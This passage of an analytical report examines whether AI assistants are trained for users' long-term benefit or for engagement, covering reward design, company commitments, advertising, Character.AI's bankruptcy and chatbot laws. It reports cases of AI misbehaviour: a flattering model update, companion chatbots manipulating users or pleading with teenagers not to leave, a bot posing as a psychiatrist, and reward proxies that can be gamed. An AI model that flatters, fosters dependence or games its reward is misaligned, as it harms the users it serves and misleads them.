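Some teenagers may also never see a reminder. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The institute concluded that ChatGPT seemed to time each chat separately, so a teenager who kept starting new chats could go on all evening without a reminder.

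OpenAI also reported that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. Most teenagers would therefore rarely use it long enough to get a reminder, and the few who use it for hours matter most.

### Is long-term benefit too slow and noisy to train on?

Critics of long-term rewards object that a company can't wait six months to find out whether a reply was good. By then, a runner using the assistant may have received hundreds of other messages, been ill, and changed jobs, so even if she is still running, it is hard to tell which message helped. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

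The objection is weaker when a company is choosing between finished versions. Suppose 30% of people using one coach are still running after six months, compared with 35% of those using another. A trial with about 1,400 runners in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer people than the 13,463 in the Fitbit trial, and a small number for a large chatbot company. The company would have to wait for the result, but it could release the better version later or withdraw a bad one.

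Training needs much more frequent feedback. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to provide it, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view.
- Train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out, and use its predictions as rewards along the way.
- Compare whole conversations by how much people regret them later.

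Recommendation systems already use something like the second method. *GenRec* (2026), which describes a system at Netflix, says that "true long-term metrics are noisy and delayed". Netflix instead learns from past data which short-term behaviour tends to precede good long-term outcomes, and gives that behaviour more weight in training.

A running coach could learn in the same way. If people who choose their own route in week three are usually still running six months later, the company could reward replies that lead people to choose a route. But perhaps keen runners choose their own routes and would have kept running anyway. A coach that pushed everyone to choose a route would then raise its reward without helping anyone. The company would need to keep checking, ideally in randomised trials, whether rewarding these replies helps people keep running in the long term.

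A long-term measure can also be the wrong one. Netflix's long-term aims include retention, but people may stay because they are satisfied or out of habit. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms found a link between long-term retention and predicted answers to some, but not all, user surveys. That link may give a company a reason to use surveys, but it doesn't show that people were better off.

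Anderson and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that companies already train on approval and engagement, which also affect people in the long run, usually without anyone checking how. That is a good reason to measure long-term outcomes, even if the measurements are too rough to train on. They suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them.

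### Who decides what is good for the user?

Tuning an assistant for well-being can sound paternalistic. A company with hundreds of millions of users would be deciding how much those people should chat, when they should hear criticism, and how many friends they should have. Many people would reasonably object if they asked for a joke and the assistant asked whether they were keeping in touch with their family.

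Anderson and colleagues answer that users should opt in, see the reasons for any pushback, and remain free to overrule it. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels still steer people. An optional mode may also miss the people who need it most, since someone who goes to an assistant for constant agreement is unlikely to switch on a coach that disagrees.

A company can't avoid the problem by leaving things as they are, because an assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings already has a standard of good behaviour built in, and few users chose it. Some alternatives are more acceptable than others. A reward based on a runner's own goal imposes much less than one based on the company's idea of a healthy life, especially if the runner can change or drop the goal. Limits on flattery are also fairly easy to defend, since few people who ask for an opinion on a business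 plan want a false one. Pressing adults to spend less time with a chatbot they enjoy is harder to justify.

Refusing to judge can be paternalistic too. OpenAI says ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should instead help the person think it through. This respects the person's right to decide, and it makes sense because ChatGPT has heard only one side. But someone who has described months of threats may need to hear that they are in danger, and giving them a list of pros and cons instead could do harm.

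The hardest cases are those where the assistant has already changed what the person wants. If the widower says he prefers the assistant's company to his neighbours', he may mean it, or he may have lost the habit of seeing them because the assistant was always there. Kirk and colleagues note that it is still hard to tell a legitimate change in someone's preferences from undue influence. The assistant could offer to help him get back in touch with his neighbours. If he refuses, it could accept that and ask again in a few months.

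## Do companies' incentives and the law favour encouragement or engagement?

A company could check whether people who use its AI running coach are still running three months later, but it needs a reason to pay for that research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published commitments not to build assistants that hold people's attention. But under the usual ways of charging, companies earn money when people keep coming back, whether or not those people make progress. American states have begun to regulate chatbots, but most of the rules concern warnings, suicidal users and children, and barely cover what companies train their models to do.

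### What OpenAI promises

In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. In one of its examples, which is the kind of encouragement supporters have in mind, ChatGPT offers practice scenarios or "a tailored pep talk" to someone preparing for a tough conversation with their boss. The pep talk works if that conversation goes better, but the app has no record of whether it does.

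OpenAI also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. It expected people who get real help to subscribe "for the long haul". OpenAI therefore has a financial interest in treating return visits as evidence of benefit, but the withdrawn update had already shown that a version can bring people back without being good for them.

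OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. Two hours of tutoring before an exam probably is, but people could reasonably disagree about a widower who chats every night. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced advertising, makes a simpler promise that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT at all.

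As worded there, neither promise mentions return visits. OpenAI could keep both and still release whichever version brings the most people back each day. Its October 2025 goal of 5% more daily users doesn't conflict with either.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The company has published tests that check models against the document. But the Model Spec covers only the model, and the product also includes features such as memory. Users and outside developers can change many of the defaults. A model may adjust its tone unprompted, but it should depart from truthfulness only when explicitly instructed.

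### Anthropic's trusted friend

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document describing the character it wants the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should avoid flattery and should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to get better at programming might not endorse relying on Claude to write it for them.

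Asking whether a person would approve of the assistant's help on reflection is useful when a student is stuck on an essay. If the student wants to become a better writer, drafting the essay for them fails this test, even if they're grateful. The test is harder to apply to emotional support, because months of talking to the assistant may change what the person would approve of on reflection. In those cases, Askell and colleagues want Claude to give support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

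They also want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people go back to for the value of the friendship and not out of compulsion. Usage figures don't show which of these reasons brings people back. The comparison with a friend is also imperfect, because a friend goes to bed, gets tired of hearing about the same quarrel and sometimes needs help in return, which limits how much anyone can rely on them. An assistant has none of these limits unless a developer adds them.

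Both companies' documents apply directly to training, which makes them more ambitious than most of the chatbot laws. But no outsider can compel either company to follow its own document, and a well-worded document doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well. On the EUDAIMONIA benchmark, Anthropic's September 2026 Claude Opus model broke the researchers' rules more often than OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did, though those rules only partly overlap with Anthropic's own.

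*AI Chatbots* (2026), a paper by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature, concludes that social media companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective at addressing harms. Published standards for chatbots may work a little better, because outsiders can test a model's answers against them more easily than they can test a social media feed that differs for every user.

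### What each way of charging rewards

A company that runs an assistant can charge a flat subscription, sell advertising or charge by use. Suppose that answering a message costs it 0.2 cents. It could charge $20 a month, show ads that bring in an average of 0.5 cents a message, or charge 1 cent a message. These invented figures give the following monthly profit from one user:

| How the company charges | User sends 300 messages | User sends 900 messages |
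|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $19.40 | $18.20 |
| Advertising | $0.90 | $2.70 |
| Fee per message | $2.40 | $7.20 |

With a flat subscription, extra chatting costs the company money, so it has no direct reason to prolong conversations. But it does need subscribers to renew. If a lighter user has a 90% chance of renewing each month, they stay for ten months on average and bring in $194. If a heavier user has a 95% chance, they stay for 20 months and bring in $364. The company therefore benefits from anything that makes cancelling feel like a loss. That could be the assistant's usefulness, but it could also be two years of stored memories or an attachment to the assistant's personality.

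None of these business models rewards a running coach that gradually hands the planning over to the runner. Once she can manage alone, she cancels, stops seeing ads or sends no more messages. The company gains only if she recommends the coach to friends or comes back with another goal. A general-purpose assistant has an advantage, because someone who has finished with running plans may still want help with taxes or Spanish.

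An employer or health insurer that pays for a coach might care more about whether people keep running. It could pay the coaching company by results, but the company would then prefer to sign up people who were going to succeed anyway.

Usage fees often come from a business rather than the person chatting. A law firm that pays by volume to summarise contracts wants short, correct answers. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model wants its users to chat longer, and it pays the model's developer more when they do. So the developer can earn money from long companion conversations while discouraging them in its own app. Askell and colleagues say that businesses building on Claude can give it a persona and change its defaults within Anthropic's policies, so what those policies allow matters as much as how Claude behaves in Anthropic's own app.

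### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on adults in the United States who used ChatGPT for free or paid $8 a month for the Go plan. More expensive plans would continue to have no ads. By October, ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

ChatGPT's ad revenue has grown quickly. In March, the American pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). The worldwide annualized figure reached $1 billion by the end of August and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. The $3 billion rate may not last, since EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate before the holiday period at $2 billion.

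Even $3 billion a year from ads is only about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while someone on the Go plan pays $96 a year. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, or about $83 for each of today's weekly users. Critics cited by Axios argue that advertising has given internet companies a reason to keep people on their services for as long as possible. Anthropic said in a Super Bowl commercial that Claude would remain free of ads.

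OpenAI replies that ads let it reach more people. This is a serious argument for anyone who favours encouragement, because a person who can't afford a coach may not be able to afford a subscription either.

The way advertisers pay also weakens the link between ad revenue and long conversations. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that in most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or outcomes, so an hour of idle chat that leads to neither earns little. OpenAI's principles for its first tests also ruled out ads near conversations about mental health and ads for users who say they are under 18 or seem to be. A lonely user's late-night conversation would often earn nothing directly, unlike a question about which running shoes to buy.

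But advertising can reward product engagement indirectly. Even when OpenAI is paid by the click, it gains from people who open ChatGPT every day because it has more chances to show them ads. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the ad system can also draw on their wider ChatGPT history, so a person who shares more may be easier to target. In March, about 85% of users were eligible for ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, so OpenAI could sell many more ads without getting anyone to chat for longer.

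OpenAI also uses separate systems to choose ads and write replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This makes it less likely that an advertiser will influence a particular answer. But OpenAI could still choose a model that brings people back more often, which would raise ad revenue even if the replies never mentioned a product.

The arrangement may change. Battelle (2026) points out in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that OpenAI, when it made its pledges, reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads. In August, OpenAI wrote that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. This doesn't show that advertising has changed how OpenAI trains its models, but the company's financial reason to change its training is growing.

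### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Heavy use doesn't necessarily make a company money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

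The company also faces investigations and private lawsuits, some of which allege that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. JCOTS describes two cases brought by states. In January 2026, Kentucky accused Character.AI of using deceptive, addictive design to hook minors. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board sued over a chatbot named Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Only the Kentucky case is directly about engagement, since a chatbot could pose as a doctor without trying to prolong conversations.

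An investment group bid $24.7 million in cash, and over $32 million in all, for Character.ai's app, its models, the brand, and users' accounts and chats at an auction that ended in early December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale involves roughly 21 million American accounts, or about $1.18 in cash per account. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without the app or the chats. A judge still has to approve the sale, at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

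The sale does not show that the courts have made engagement optimisation unprofitable. Character.AI blamed its costs, and the low price may reflect its legal troubles as much as the value of its users. The new owner will also have to make a loss-making app profitable, which is a reason to charge more, show more ads or get people to use it more.

The sale also shows that a bankrupt company may sell what users have confided in its assistant. That risk matters for coaching, because a good coach needs to know about a person's injuries, fears and missed weeks. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the transfer of users' chats and argued that the buyer should keep Character.AI's original privacy promises. More than 2 million of the accounts belong to minors, though Character.AI says it won't transfer those accounts or their data.

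### What the new laws cover

State legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. New York passed the first such rules in 2025, requiring companies that run AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

California followed later that year with SB 243, which several other states used as a model. A company that runs a companion chatbot must have a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. For users it knows are minors, the company must also prevent sexually explicit material, disclose that the chatbot isn't human, and remind them every three hours to take a break.

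A rule can govern what a company rewards in training, how it designs the product, or only what warnings and crisis help it provides. Sorted this way, the main American measures look like this:

| Measure | Status | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion rules | Passed in 2025 | Crisis response |
| California's SB 243 | Passed in 2025 | Crisis response; for minors, also warnings and sexual content |
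| Typical 2026 state bills | 16 bills signed | Warnings, crisis response and reporting; for minors, some design |
| KIDS Act (federal) | Passed by the House | Warnings, crisis help and break reminders in its chatbot rules |
| SAFE BOTs Act (federal) | Introduced | Warnings, crisis response and break reminders for minors |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Introduced | Warnings, harmful content and minors' access to AI companions |
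| Two Virginia bills | Sent for study | Warnings and crisis response; also dependence and, for minors, design |

The typical provisions don't cover what a company may reward in training. The closest are limits on manipulative design and unpredictable rewards for minors, since a company may have to retrain a model to stop it from pleading with a teenager who says goodbye. A company could comply with the rest by adding the right notices and hotline numbers, and still choose its models by how often users return.

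The break reminders would also reach very few people, since hardly any teenagers on ChatGPT use it for three hours straight.

One of the Virginia bills went further and would have required companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk. This targets the harm itself, but it would be difficult to carry out, because most of the cases in OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment may be false alarms. Companies would also have to monitor private conversations closely. The other bill would have kept minors away from companion chatbots capable of putting "mirroring" ahead of the minors' safety, which comes close to a rule against flattery.

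Congress has not passed a chatbot law. The proposed SAFE BOTs Act would prevent states from passing their own laws on the same matters, so a weak federal rule could replace stronger state ones. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and SpaceXAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked what they do to test safety, limit harm to children, and tell users and parents about the risks. The inquiry sets no rules, but it could reveal what companies measure when they choose between versions of a model.

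Many laws focus on children partly for political reasons. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS found documented harm among both adults and minors, and the trials on loneliness and dependence were done with adults. The laws therefore give the most protection to the group that researchers have studied least, although lawmakers don't have to wait for trials before protecting children.

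Laws aimed at companion chatbots may also miss much of the problem. A 2026 Pew survey cited by JCOTS found that 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and many people get that support from general-purpose assistants. JCOTS concludes that lawmakers shouldn't treat the two kinds of product differently.

### Meta's settlement over addictive design

States can also challenge engagement optimisation in court. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). The agreement ended a trial in which states accused Meta of designing addictive products for children. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, reports a total of up to $17.1 billion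 and 29 states, while Associated Press reports claims by nearly every state.

The settlement concerns how Meta designed its products, so it bears more directly on this question than a rule about warnings does. But it covers social media, not chatbots, and because the trial ended early, it set no precedent on when a design is unlawfully addictive. Still, other companies can now weigh the size of the settlement against the income from keeping teenagers online. In its case against Character.AI, Kentucky makes a similar accusation about a chatbot.

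*Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) reports that Meta also called on YouTube and TikTok to join it in setting time limits for teenagers. The appeal is self-interested, but a company that limits use on its own may indeed lose teenagers to a competitor, giving up income without reducing the time they spend on their phones. An assistant that flatters less than its competitors could lose users in the same way. A law that applies to every company avoids this problem, which is one of the better arguments against relying on voluntary standards.

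### Objections to stricter rules

JCOTS recommends that lawmakers regulate design features rather than content. Its options include a break reminder every two hours for all users, a summary of use after each session, and a ban on making a chat harder to leave than to continue. It also suggests that the default version of every chatbot should limit flattery and avoid simulated empathy, with other versions available to people who create an account. That would come close to regulating what models are trained to do, since a company would probably have to train or instruct a model differently to comply.

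Such rules may conflict with freedom of speech. American lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, and whether users have a right to receive it. Regulating a chatbot's design rather than its content doesn't fully avoid the dispute, because the design consists partly of sentences. For example, a chatbot can make it harder to leave by saying "You're leaving already?", but a law against this would restrict words. Requiring that the button for deleting an account be easy to find raises much less of a free-speech problem. JCOTS considers it too early to know whether companies will challenge the state laws on these grounds.

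Another objection is that adults should be free to choose a warm or even flattering chatbot. Making the limits defaults would partly meet this objection, since people could still switch. But turning off simulated empathy by default could deprive people of something valuable, because a caring chatbot relieves loneliness better than a formal one, at least briefly. A lonely person might also be embarrassed to create an account and ask for the intimate version. Limiting flattery by default seems easier to justify than limiting warmth.

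Rules for minors burden adults too. To treat teenagers differently, a company has to estimate or check people's ages, which may mean collecting more personal information from everyone.

Enforcement may be the hardest problem. JCOTS notes that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, that no technical agency exists to clarify them, and that attorneys general have few staff and many other consumer cases. SB 243 lost the support of many advocacy groups after legislators added exemptions at the industry's request, including for video games and smart speakers. One of the Virginia bills would have relied less on the state by letting harmed users sue. It would also have set penalties of up to $50,000 a day for each violation.

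A ban on training for engagement would be harder still to enforce. Instead of rewarding minutes of use, a company could reward a prediction of user satisfaction that rises and falls with them, and an inspector reading the list of reward signals might see nothing wrong. Regulators would do better to test what the assistant does. For example, the audit of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye would cost a state very little to repeat every few months.

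That kind of test works for manipulative replies but not for slower effects, such as users seeing less of their friends. Regulators would need the companies' own data to study those. JCOTS recommends mandatory risk assessments and incident reports, and a review of the law after a year. Incident reports would mostly capture the worst cases. Requiring companies to disclose the results of large A/B tests, including what happened to the heaviest users, would reveal more about whether they chose a version because it helped people or because it brought them back.
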